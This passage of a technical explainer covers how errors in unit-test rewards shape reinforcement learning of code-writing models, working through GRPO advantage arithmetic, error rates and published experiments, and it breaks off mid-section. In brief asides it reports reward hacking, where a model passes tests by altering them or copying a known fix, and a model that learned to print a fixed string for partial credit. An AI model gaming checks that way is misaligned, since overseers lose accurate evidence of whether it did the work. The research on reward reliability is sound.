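# How errors in test-based rewards affect reinforcement learning of code models

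## How a test result becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning on test results trains language models to write programs. The model receives a task in ordinary language and writes a program. A computer runs the program on a set of tests, each pairing an input with the expected output. The training algorithm then makes programs that passed more likely and programs that failed less likely. Nobody has to grade the attempts by hand, so a developer can repeat the cycle millions of times. This method is a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which also covers mathematics problems with checkable answers. In RLVR, the verifier is whatever assigns the reward.

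A test suite is an imperfect verifier. It checks a program on only a few of its possible inputs, so some wrong programs pass. The expected outputs, whether written by a person or generated by software, can also be wrong, which causes some correct programs to fail. The learning algorithm receives only the test results, so it trains on the incorrect ones in the same way as the correct ones.

### One task, one training step

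Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the largest number in a list. The model being trained, called the policy, assigns a probability to every program it might write. The training software sends it the prompt and samples, say, eight programs. Each program is called a rollout, and the eight form a group. Because sampling is random, the programs differ. One sorts the list and takes the last item, another loops through the list, and a third has a bug.

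Next the software runs each program against the tests. In the simplest scheme, a program that passes every test gets a reward of 1 and any other program gets 0, though some trainers use the fraction of tests passed as the reward. The algorithm compares the rewards within the group and gives each program an advantage, a positive or negative number. It then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make programs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The next step starts from the updated model.

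Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe a large run of this kind at the Chinese company DeepSeek. For competition problems in programming, the reward came from running the model's code against predefined test cases. Each step took 32 questions with 16 sampled answers apiece, and the training of the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero lasted 10,400 steps, which comes to about 5.3 million answers across mathematics, code and other subjects. The algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and its advantage formula is short:

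Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, μ is the average reward in its group, and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The full algorithm also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalizes drift from a reference model, but neither changes the advantage. When rewards are 0 or 1 and k of G rollouts pass, μ = k/G and σ = √(k(G − k))/G (Bay and Yearick, 2026, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*).

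With two passes out of eight, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.433. Each passing program gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each failing program gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. GRPO applies a program's advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in it. A mistaken verdict therefore affects the program's correct lines as much as its faulty ones.

Now let the tests get a single verdict wrong. Because μ and σ belong to the whole group, all eight advantages move.

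| Verdicts in a group with two correct programs | μ | σ | Advantage of each accepted program | Advantage of each rejected program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight right (2 accepted) | 0.250 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| One wrong program accepted (3 accepted) | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| One correct program rejected (1 accepted) | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

If a wrong program passes the tests, its advantage rises from −0.58 to +1.29. The two correct programs drop from +1.73 to the same value, and the five wrong programs that still fail are penalized more than before. If the tests instead reject one of the two correct programs, its advantage falls from +1.73 to −0.38, the same as that of the wrong programs. The remaining correct program is then the only one with a positive advantage.

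Groups in which all the programs deserve the same verdict are even more sensitive to test errors. When all eight programs fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task in that step. If all eight programs for a hard task are wrong, accurate tests therefore leave the policy unchanged, but one mistaken pass gives a wrong program an advantage of 2.65, with no correct program in the group to offset it. Mistaken rejections can also remove a useful signal. If only one of the eight programs is correct and the tests reject it, the policy can't learn from the group's only success.

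*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that dividing by σ enlarges the advantages on tasks where nearly all rollouts pass or nearly all fail, because σ is small there. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division and uses rᵢ − μ alone, the form given in the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Bay and Yearick show that, other things equal, the size of the whole update is proportional to σ under GRPO and to σ² under Dr. GRPO. A group of eight with a single pass therefore produces 66 percent of the update of an evenly split group under GRPO and 44 percent under Dr. GRPO, so a lone mistaken pass on a hard task has relatively more effect under GRPO.

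### Wrong programs that pass and correct programs that fail

A false positive is a wrong program that the tests accept. Here is one for the largest-number task:

```python
def largest(xs):
    best = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

Suppose a model writes a function to find the largest number in a list but sets the initial maximum to zero. On the lists [3, 1, 2], [7] and [−1, 4], the function correctly returns 3, 7 and 4. On [−5, −2], it returns 0 instead of −2. If the test suite has no list containing only negative numbers, this program earns the full reward.

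A false negative is a correct program that the tests reject. Take the task of returning the number of days in a year of the Gregorian calendar:

```python
def days_in_year(y):
    leap = y % 4 == 0 and (y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 == 0)
    return 366 if leap else 365
```

Century years are leap years only when they are divisible by 400, so 1900 had 365 days, and the function correctly returns 365. If whoever wrote the tests forgot this rule and entered 366 as the expected output, the correct program fails. The same test also passes a program that wrongly treats every fourth year as a leap year and so returns 366.

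*The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), reports stranger faults in real test suites. Some tests hard-code typographical errors as the expected output, and others test functions unrelated to the stated task. According to the paper, false positives reinforce incorrect behavior during training, and false negatives penalize correct behavior. The paper counts reward hacking as a special case of the false positive, in which the model passes the tests without solving the task, for instance by finding the original fix online or by altering the tests.

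Two rates summarize these mistakes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct programs that they reject. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, build their theory of how learning proceeds under such errors on a combination of the two, Youden's index:

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

J is a correct program's chance of passing (1 − FNR) minus a wrong program's chance of passing (FPR). It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and negative when wrong programs pass more often than correct ones. A suite with an FPR of 20 percent and an FNR of 10 percent has a J of 0.7. The suite with the bad test for 1900 has a J of −1 on a group that contains only correct programs and programs that treat every fourth year as a leap year.

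These figures depend on the programs the policy writes as well as on the test suite. If a suite has no all-negative list, its FPR rises with the share of wrong programs that start their search from zero. The rates can therefore drift during training even if the tests stay the same.

Research on corrupted feedback is older than code models. Natarajan and colleagues showed in 2013 that a classifier can learn from randomly flipped labels if the flip rate for each class is known and the training loss corrects for the flips. According to *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026), Everitt and colleagues (2017) formalized the corrupted reward channel and identified conditions under which optimal behavior can still be recovered, and Wang and colleagues (2020) proposed estimators robust to perturbed rewards.

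### Rate, direction and structure

Most studies report how often the verifier errs. That figure, the rate, leaves out a good deal.

J does not show whether a verifier's errors are mostly false positives or mostly false negatives. An FPR of 20 percent with an FNR of 10 percent gives the same J as the reverse, but the two verifiers reward different mixes of programs. On a task that the policy solves 5 percent of the time, 81 percent of the rewarded programs are wrong under the verifier with the higher FPR, compared with 70 percent under the other. Most of the policy's programs for hard tasks are wrong, so many wrong programs are rewarded even when the FPR is modest.

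It also leaves out the structure of the errors. Two distinctions matter here, and the first is between random and persistent error. A random error is redrawn each time the verifier gives a reward, regardless of the program's content, so the same program may fail today and pass tomorrow. Over many encounters, such errors tend to average out. A persistent error, which some papers call systematic, recurs whenever the same program, or the same kind of program, comes up. The every-fourth-year program passes each time the policy writes it, each pass makes the policy more likely to write it again, and later verdicts from the same suite don't correct the mistake.

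The other distinction is between errors that affect each rollout independently and errors that a whole group shares. Plesner and colleagues illustrate it with a grid of eight rollouts by three tests, in which each cell records whether one program passed one test. In their experiments, they flip single cells, whole rows (one program's results), whole columns (one test's results for every program), or the entire grid. They redraw the flips each time a problem comes up, so all four schemes are random in the sense above and don't cover persistent blind spots.

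The schemes can produce very different training signals even when they share an error rate. At a rate of 10 percent, flipping whole rows independently leaves only 43 percent of groups of eight unchanged (0.9 to the eighth power), and the errors in the other groups can change how the programs rank. Flipping the entire grid leaves 90 percent of groups unchanged and reverses the sign of every advantage in the other 10 percent, without changing its size. Plesner and colleagues also analyze a version that decides separately, for the whole group, whether to turn all failures into passes and whether to turn all passes into failures. If each has a 10 percent chance, 81 percent of groups keep their advantages, 1 percent have them reversed, and 18 percent end up with identical rewards, which provide no training signal. This version and whole-grid flips both reduce the average advantage to 0.8 times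 its clean value, and the verifier's accuracy would not distinguish between them.

### When language models write the tests

Developers turn to language models for tests because ready-made ones are scarce. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) gives an example from the preparation of fine-tuning data, before DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning. The team had 5,151 problems from the competition site Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, but the sites do not publish the original tests, so the team used an earlier model to write programs that generate test inputs. It then removed invalid tests by checking them against correct submissions, which guards against false negatives. From the remaining tests, it selected ones that exposed flaws in incorrect submissions, which guards against false positives. Both steps require submissions already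 known to be correct or incorrect, which a new task does not have.

Without such checks, the error rate is more of a concern. Rad and colleagues expect test coverage and fidelity to deteriorate as problems get harder, until, in the extreme, passing has almost no relation to being correct. The direction of error is harder to predict, because a model that writes tests can omit edge cases, which lets wrong programs pass, and can also miscalculate expected outputs, which makes correct programs fail.

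The structure of the errors is probably the larger concern. A developer usually generates a suite once and stores it. The same deterministic program then gets the same verdict in every pass through the data, and every rollout in a group faces the same tests, so by default the errors persist and affect all programs with the same fault alike. Only timeouts and programs whose output varies from run to run add some randomness. The test writer and the policy may also be similar models with similar gaps. A model that leaves out the century rule for leap years when it writes a program may well leave it out when it writes the test. The suite would then fail to test, or worse, test incorrectly, the cases the policy tends to get wrong. Rad and colleagues make a similar point, that AI-generated supervision can introduce systematic bias as well as random noise, but they offer it as motivation and do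 not measure it.

### The yardstick is also a test suite

To compute an FPR or an FNR, an experimenter has to know which programs are correct, but no algorithm can determine this for every program. The Qwen Team cite Rice's theorem of 1953, which rules out such an algorithm for any non-trivial question about what a program computes. Studies of code models therefore rely on a reference verifier, usually a more thorough test suite. When experimenters inject errors into the tests on purpose, the reference is the original tests. The studies count a training verdict as mistaken when it disagrees with the reference.

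Plesner and colleagues use the three unit tests that come with each problem in MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises, as their "error-free" verifier, but they note that passing a finite suite does not establish that a program is correct on every input. The measured error rates omit any error that the training tests share with this reference. If neither suite contains a list of negative numbers, the program that starts its search from zero counts as correct, and a policy that learns to write it appears to have improved.

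## From errors in single tests to errors in the reward

A training suite usually contains many tests, and the reward combines their results into one number. Learning depends on the error rates of this number, which can differ greatly from the error rate of a single test. These rates vary with whether the reward requires every test to pass (the all-pass rule) or equals the share of tests passed (the fraction-passed rule).

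### When every test must pass

Suppose a task has m tests, and each has a wrong expected output with probability e, independently of the others. Assume also that such a faulty test rejects every program. A correct program then passes the suite only if none of the tests is faulty:

P(correct program passes) = (1 − e)^m

For a given wrong program, let d be the probability that a sound test catches it. The program gets past one test only if the test is sound and misses the bug, so

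P(wrong program passes) = ((1 − e)(1 − d))^m

The second expression is the FPR, and the FNR is 1 minus the first. Subtracting the second from the first gives Youden's index:

J = (1 − e)^m × (1 − (1 − d)^m)

As m grows, the factor on the right rises because more tests catch more bugs, while the factor on the left falls because each new test may be faulty. The table shows the result for assumed rates of e = 0.02 and d = 0.05. Calculations here and below are the author's unless a source is named.

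| Tests (m) | FNR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 70% | 0.20 |
| 25 | 40% | 17% | 0.44 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.1% | 0.13 |

J rises with the number of tests up to 25 and then falls. With five tests, most wrong programs still pass. A hundred tests reject nearly all wrong programs but also most correct ones.

Better tests raise that peak. If e falls to 0.01, the best suite has 35 tests and a J of 0.59. If e stays at 0.02 but each sound test catches half of the wrong programs, five tests give a J of 0.88. A developer who can write a few discriminating tests therefore has good reason to prefer them to many weak ones.

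The formula underestimates the FPR because some bugs are much harder to catch than others. Suppose a sound test has a 0.095 probability of catching each program in one half of the wrong programs and a 0.005 probability for each program in the other half. The average is still 0.05, but the FPR at 25 tests rises from 17 to 29 percent, since most programs with the harder bugs pass every sound test.

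### How one faulty test affects a task

A wrong expected output in a stored test stays wrong every time the test is run, so a correct program fails that test every time. In the example with 25 tests, about 60 percent of tasks have no faulty test. Correct programs always pass on these tasks, and J is 0.72. On the other 40 percent, correct programs always fail, and J is 0. The FNR of 40 percent is therefore the share of tasks on which correct programs always fail, rather than the chance of failure on each task.

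When a faulty test on one of those tasks rejects every program, including the wrong ones, the policy learns nothing from that task. The outcome is worse when only a wrong program earns a reward because it shares the test's mistake, as in the leap-year example.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, give an example of a faulty test from a competition problem about a tree, a network without loops. The input lists each vertex's total distance to all the others, and the program must find the edge lengths, which have to be whole numbers of at least 1. One generated test describes eight vertices in a line, with totals of 32 for the first vertex and 28 for the second. Moving from the first to the second brings six vertices closer by the length of the edge between them. The total drops by 4, so that edge would have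 to be 4/6 long. No valid answer exists, yet the test's expected output is a list of lengths that begins with 0. A program that screens test inputs accepted this one, and the test then rejected correct answers from Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters.

Such tests were common even after screening. Zhang and colleagues inspected the accepted tests by hand and found that about 10 percent were invalid. Some of these are probably harmless, because all-pass training on these suites beat all-pass training on the original ones. If every invalid test rejected all correct programs, and the invalid tests were spread randomly across the suites, correct code would pass a suite of 40 tests on only 1.5 percent of tasks, which does not fit that result. An invalid test may be harmless because its expected output comes from running a reference solution, and other correct programs may return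 the same output on an input that breaks the rules.

Faulty tests may also be concentrated in a few tasks. If 2 percent of all tests are faulty but the faulty ones all belong to a tenth of the tasks, suites of 25 tests block correct code on about 10 percent of tasks instead of 40 percent. *The Verification Horizon* contains evidence of such clustering in repository-level programming tasks. Unclear instructions or mismatched tests were much more common among tasks that a Qwen model never solved than among tasks it solved often, so a task that no rollout solves may be broken rather than hard.

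Developers can use that pattern to filter training data. In *Klear-Reasoner*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2025) kept only the tasks on which DeepSeek-R1's estimated success rate over 16 attempts was at least 0.5. Over 100 training steps, the filtered data gave consistently better results on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent competition problems. The team attributes the gain to fewer false negatives, although such a filter also removes sound but difficult tasks.

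Another option is to vary the tests. *Magistral* (Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a report on Mistral's reasoning models, describes drawing 20 tests at random for each group and requiring a program to pass them all. If a task has 100 tests and two are faulty, 64 percent of such draws avoid both, so correct code can earn a reward most of the times the task comes up, whereas it never could if all 100 tests were used. But 20 tests catch fewer bugs than 100.

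### Paying for the fraction passed

Under the fraction-passed rule, the same assumptions give a correct program an average reward of 1 − e, or 0.98, and a wrong program an average reward of (1 − e)(1 − d), or 0.931. Adding tests does not change these averages, but it makes each program's score vary less around its average.

If the reward is the fraction of tests passed, a test that rejects every program lowers every reward in the group by the same amount, and GRPO cancels this when it subtracts the group average. For example, if one of 25 tests is faulty in this way, a group might have two correct programs that pass 24 tests and six wrong programs that pass 23. The correct programs get 0.96 and the wrong ones 0.92. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, their advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, the same as if correct programs had received 1 and wrong ones 0. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by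 the standard deviation, so its advantages have the right signs but are 1/25 as large as they would be with rewards of 1 and 0. An all-pass reward gives every program 0, so every advantage is 0.

The cancellation is exact only if the faulty test treats every program alike. Plesner and colleagues inject random flips under the fraction-passed rule, and these flips also give credit to programs that should have failed. With a flip probability of p, a clean reward of r becomes p + (1 − 2p)r on average, which narrows the gap between any two programs' average rewards.

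The fraction-passed rule has a drawback when no program in a group is correct. All-pass gives such a group no signal, but fraction-passed makes the higher-scoring wrong programs more likely, and dividing by the standard deviation can make this update very large. If one wrong program passes 21 of 25 tests and the other seven pass none, its advantage is +2.65, the same as a fully correct program would get in its place. Whether such updates help depends on whether programs that pass more tests are closer to a correct solution.

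Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, tested this on 392 tasks for which the policy had produced no fully passing program. They applied one small update, using the fraction of tests passed as the reward, and found almost no change in the probability of a known correct solution. Some programs pushed the policy toward the correct solution and others pushed it away, so their effects largely canceled.

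They then had DeepSeek-R1 sort the failed programs into those that a small repair could fix and those with an unsuitable approach. Of the 392 tasks, 318 had both kinds. In 116 of these (36.5 percent), the best-scoring unsuitable program passed more tests than the best repairable one. In 225 of the 392 tasks (57.4 percent), at least one unsuitable program had a positive advantage while a repairable one had a negative advantage. One task was to compute products of the numbers in a grid modulo 12345. A program that built enormous integers and divided them passed 84 percent of the tests before it began to time out, and it outscored a program that had a more useful approach but contained a logical error. A language model assigned the labels, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the results from the probe of the update.

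### Training with each rule

Li and colleagues also ran the most thorough comparison of the two rules. They trained three models for 768 steps on 3,521 problems from LiveCodeBench and the programming exercise site LeetCode, with 16 rollouts per problem. They used both GRPO and RLOO. RLOO compares each reward with the average of the others in the group and does not divide by the standard deviation. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved with one sampled program (pass@1) and with at least one of 16 (pass@16).

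| Model and algorithm | pass@1, all-pass | pass@1, fraction | pass@16, all-pass | pass@16, fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

The rules give nearly equal pass@1 scores except on Qwen3-4B, where all-pass scores 2.2 points higher. On pass@16, all-pass scores higher in every row, by 1.7 to 2.3 points. In the first row's setting, fraction-passed training improved faster at the start, but its lead faded. This early gain was smaller with RLOO, and Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation had amplified the partial rewards.

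Two refinements did not change the conclusion. Weighting difficult tests more heavily gave 40.4 on pass@1 and 55.3 on pass@16. Using fraction-passed for the first 256 steps and all-pass afterward gave 40.6 and 57.8, almost the same as using all-pass throughout.

Rastogi and colleagues got a similar result with a 24-billion-parameter model. Their system discards groups in which all rewards are equal, and the fraction-passed reward cut the discarded data to a third. But after 250 steps, the model trained with this reward scored 2 percent lower on LiveCodeBench. They suspect that partial rewards gave a false signal in favor of incorrect solutions.

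Su and colleagues found the opposite. After 100 steps, their model scored 61.0 on LiveCodeBench with fraction-passed and 59.2 with all-pass. The short run may explain part of the difference, since fraction-passed also led early in Li and colleagues' main experiment. Faulty tests may also explain some of it, because Su and colleagues had noticed tests in open-source datasets that made correct code fail. The other two teams had cleaner tests. The LeetCode tests in Li and colleagues' data had been checked against accepted solutions. When no known solution matched a test's expected output, Rastogi and colleagues replaced that output with the solutions' most common answer. Their two experiments therefore measured the harm of rewarding partly wrong programs in settings where tolerance of faulty tests could help least.

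The harm from partial credit is more obvious when earning it takes no skill. *Agnostics* (2025) describes an experiment in the programming language Lua that gave a reward of 0.2 to any program that ran without an error but produced a wrong answer. The partial reward rose faster than the full one during training, and the model often printed a fixed string such as "0" regardless of the problem. It eventually solved fewer problems than a comparison model.

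### Rules that combine the two

Some trainers keep partial credit but restrict it. For tasks that ask a model to change existing software, *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) sets the reward to the fraction of requested checks that the new code satisfies, or to 0 if any test of existing behavior fails. Satisfying 3 of 12 checks earns 0.25 if all the older tests pass, but satisfying all 12 and breaking one of 100 older tests earns 0. The requirement that every older test pass is as vulnerable to a faulty test as any all-pass suite, but these tests are probably more reliable than newly generated ones because the existing software already passes them.

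Zhang and colleagues designed their reward specifically for test suites with faulty tests. A program receives 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and otherwise one tenth of its pass rate. A program that passes 39 of 40 tests gets 0.0975, compared with 1.1 for passing all 40. If one program in a group passes every test, those that narrowly fail usually get negative advantages. If a faulty test keeps every program from passing the full suite, the partial scores still rank the programs, and GRPO scales up the small differences between them when it divides by the group's standard deviation.

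This protection fails if a wrong program passes the faulty test. Suppose one such program passes all 40 tests, two correct programs pass 39 each, and five other wrong programs pass 30 each. The wrong program that passes every test gets an advantage of +2.64, while each correct program gets −0.33.

The reward is part of RobustTests, a method that also creates the tests. A language model writes programs that pass some of a task's existing tests but not all, then writes new tests meant to expose those programs' faults. The method checks the new tests for validity and uses clustering to select ones that catch different faults. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO on about 3,300 competition problems, with eight rollouts per problem and about 40 tests each. The model scored 68.39 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 65.25 to 66.21 when the tests came from four other methods.

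That comparison changes two things at once, since the four alternatives used an all-pass reward. A separate experiment holds the tests fixed and changes only the reward:

| Tests used in training | All-pass | Stepwise reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+, the original suites | 65.41 | 66.30 | 0.89 |
| RobustTests | 67.84 | 68.39 | 0.55 |
| RobustTests without the input screening | 66.02 | 67.21 | 1.19 |

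The full method scored 2.98 points higher than all-pass training on CodeContests+, with 2.43 points coming from better tests and 0.55 from the stepwise reward. The stepwise reward helped most when Zhang and colleagues removed the screening program, which had rejected about 30 percent of the generated tests as invalid. Without that program, the stepwise reward raised the model from the 91.3rd to the 93.6th percentile of human contestants on Codeforces problems. In the other two conditions, it raised the model by less than one percentile point.

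The arithmetic predicts this pattern for a reward that tolerates faulty tests. The evidence is thin, however, because Zhang and colleagues report one score per condition, with no spread across repeated runs, and the differences on LiveCodeBench are around one point. They also found that setting the partial reward to zero clearly lowered performance, but changing it between 0.05 and 0.20 made little difference, probably because GRPO rescales the rewards in any group where no program passes every test.

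## Why randomly redrawn errors slow learning, and when they reverse it

If a verifier's errors are random and do not depend on what a program contains, they still give many groups of rollouts misleading advantages. But a training run includes thousands of groups, and its course depends mainly on the average update. Rad and colleagues calculate that average for GRPO and derive an equation for how the policy's share of wrong programs changes. In their equation, the sign of J determines whether the policy improves or gets worse, and the amount of noise affects only how fast it changes.

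### From error rates to advantages

Take one task, and let p be the probability that the policy writes a wrong program. A rollout passes if it is correct and the verifier accepts it, or if it is wrong and the verifier makes a mistake. The average reward is therefore

q = (1 − p)(1 − FNR) + p × FPR = (1 − FNR) − Jp

Every reward is 0 or 1, so the noisy reward has standard deviation σ̃ = √(q(1 − q)). Under a perfect verifier, the standard deviation is σ = √(p(1 − p)).

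A correct program earns 1 − FNR on average, which is Jp more than q. A wrong program earns FPR on average, which is J(1 − p) less than q. Dividing by σ̃ gives the average advantages:

- correct program: +Jp/σ̃
- wrong program: −J(1 − p)/σ̃
- gap between them: J/σ̃

For example, if the policy solves a task a quarter of the time, p is 0.75. With a perfect verifier, the advantages are +1.73 for correct programs and −0.58 for incorrect ones, as in the earlier group with two correct programs out of eight, and the gap is 2.31. If the verifier instead has an FPR of 20 percent and an FNR of 10 percent, J is 0.7, the average reward is 0.375, and σ̃ is 0.484. The advantages then shrink to +1.08 and −0.36. The update still favors correct programs, but the gap is 63 percent of what it is with a perfect verifier.

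### How the gap changes the policy

To turn advantages into learning, Rad and colleagues write p in terms of a logit, z = ln(p/(1 − p)), which training can raise or lower. Each sampled program changes z in proportion to its advantage. A wrong program contributes its advantage times 1 − p, and a correct program contributes its advantage times −p. The average change in one step, with learning rate η, is

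η[p(1 − p) × (advantage if wrong) − (1 − p)p × (advantage if correct)] = −ηp(1 − p)J/σ̃

A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. The equation for p is therefore

dp/dt = −η (J/σ̃) [p(1 − p)]²

where t counts training steps. Learning is slow when p is close to 0 or 1, because the policy then rarely samples both correct and wrong programs and because a change in the logit barely moves the probability. With a perfect verifier, the speed is proportional to [p(1 − p)]^1.5. This is highest for a task that the policy solves half the time, and about a fifth as high for a task that it solves 10 percent of the time.

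A real policy has many ways to be right or wrong. Rad and colleagues sort its programs into types, such as programs that find the largest number by sorting and programs that use a loop. The shares of these types follow a replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection:

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here pᵢ is the share of type i, fᵢ is its fitness, and f̄ is the average fitness. Types with above-average fitness spread and the others decline. Under GRPO, a type's fitness depends on its advantage and on how common it already is, because the policy samples common types more often. When J is positive, the total share of wrong programs falls. Among the correct types, the one that was most common at the start eventually displaces the others.

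Learning also slows when there are many types of program. The equation for p gains a factor that is largest when all correct programs belong to one type and all wrong programs to another. If there are instead ten equally likely correct types and ten equally likely wrong ones, p changes a tenth as fast. Whether p rises or falls still depends only on J.

### Learning, drift and unlearning

If J is positive, p falls toward 0 from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1, and the policy eventually solves the task every time. If J is negative, p rises toward 1, and the policy loses the ability to solve it. If J is 0, the average update is zero, but individual updates still vary because each group contains only a few rollouts, so p drifts randomly.

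Even a verifier that accepts half of the wrong programs therefore improves the policy, as long as it accepts more than half of the correct ones. But a verifier with high overall accuracy can make the policy worse. Suppose 95 percent of the programs for a hard task are wrong, and the verifier accepts 10 percent of the wrong programs but only 5 percent of the correct ones. It judges 86 percent of the programs correctly, mostly by rejecting wrong ones, but J is −0.05.

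A positive J cannot help with a task that the policy never solves. If p is exactly 1, the policy produces no correct programs to make more likely, so p stays at 1. If the error rates change during training, the sign of J at each moment determines which way p moves.

### How much slower

Rad and colleagues summarize their result as "rate, not fate": for any positive J, training on noisy rewards ends where training on clean rewards would, only later. They estimate the delay from J alone, so that training at J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps. (Their formula gives the ratio of noisy to clean speed as proportional to 1/J, but this example shows that they mean J.)

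The delay also depends on the policy's success rate. Dividing the noisy equation by the clean one gives a speed ratio of

J × σ/σ̃

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression for the factor by which noise shrinks GRPO's gradient. If the FPR and FNR are both 10 percent, J is 0.8. At a success rate of 50 percent, σ and σ̃ are both 0.5, so the factor is 0.80. At 95 percent, σ falls to 0.218, but σ̃ falls only to 0.347 because false negatives still add variation, so the factor is 0.50. The table compares this case with two others that have the same J.

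| FPR | FNR | Speed at 5% success | Speed at 50% success | Speed at 95% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0% | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 0% | 20% | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.41 |

False positives slow learning most on tasks that the policy rarely solves, where there are many wrong programs to accept by mistake, while false negatives slow it most on tasks that the policy usually solves. Under Dr. GRPO, σ and σ̃ drop out, so the factor is J at every success rate.

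These differences add up over a whole run. When both error rates are 10 percent, the two-type equation implies that going from 10 to 90 percent success takes 1.4 times as long as with clean rewards, and going from 90 to 99 percent takes 2.7 times as long. An estimate from J alone would be 1.25 times in both cases.

The slowdown near the end has a simple mathematical form. When the verifier makes no false negatives, σ̃ shrinks toward 0 as p does, since nearly every program passes. GRPO divides by this small number, which magnifies the penalty on the few remaining wrong programs, and p falls in proportion to 1/t². With false negatives, some correct programs keep failing, so σ̃ never gets close to 0 and the magnification stops. The error then falls only as 1/t:

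- FNR = 0: p ≈ 4/(η²Jt²)
- FNR > 0: p ≈ √(FNR(1 − FNR))/(ηJt)

Reducing the remaining error to a tenth takes about 3.2 times as many steps under the first formula and 10 times as many under the second. A learning curve that follows the second formula can look flat long before it stops rising.

### A test on Python programs

Rad and colleagues tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to write Python. They used 10,239 training problems and 594 validation problems, each with public and hidden tests. They treated the full tests' results as correct and randomly changed them at chosen rates. Each run used GRPO with eight rollouts per problem and no penalty for diverging from the starting model. Runs lasted 1,410 steps, or two passes through the data, and each setting was run five times.

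The untrained model solved about 12.8 percent of the validation problems on the first attempt. The table shows the results after training. Its last two columns give the measured gain and a rough prediction, each as a fraction of its value for clean rewards. The prediction comes from putting that initial success rate into the speed factor above.

| J | FPR | FNR | Problems solved | Change in points | Measured gain relative to clean | Predicted starting speed relative to clean |
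|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 | 0.08 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 | −1.58 | −0.07 |

The direction of change matches the theory. The model improved at every positive J, barely changed at J = 0 and collapsed at J = −0.1.

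The two runs at J = 0.3 also make sense given the speed factor. The model was solving fewer than one problem in six, and at such low success rates false positives slow learning more than false negatives do. The factor therefore correctly predicts that the run with false positives would do worse. Rad and colleagues connect the difference between the runs to the late-time formulas, but those formulas describe a policy that has nearly finished learning, and they favor the run without false negatives, which is the one that did worse.

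The collapse was faster than the equation predicts. At J = −0.1, the signal is only slightly misleading, so the decline should be slow, but the measured loss was more than 20 times what the starting speed implies. Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating model writes longer answers that hit the length limit, and the software gives such answers a reward of 0. This adds false negatives and pushes J further down. Another likely reason is that the equation treats each task separately, while a real update changes parameters that the model uses for every task.

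The result at J = 0 may not carry over to other models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause. Proposed explanations include a side effect of limiting the size of updates and the possibility that the model had seen the test problems before this training.

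The experiment does not show whether the end points are the same. Accuracy was still increasing at every positive J when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues say they take no position on where the curves would end. Even the model trained on clean rewards was far from the theoretical end point, at which the policy solves every task.

### When a penalty lowers the end point

El Mansouri and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, proving that noisy rewards lower the final success rate however long training lasts. The difference comes from a part of the training objective that Rad and colleagues leave out of their main equation.

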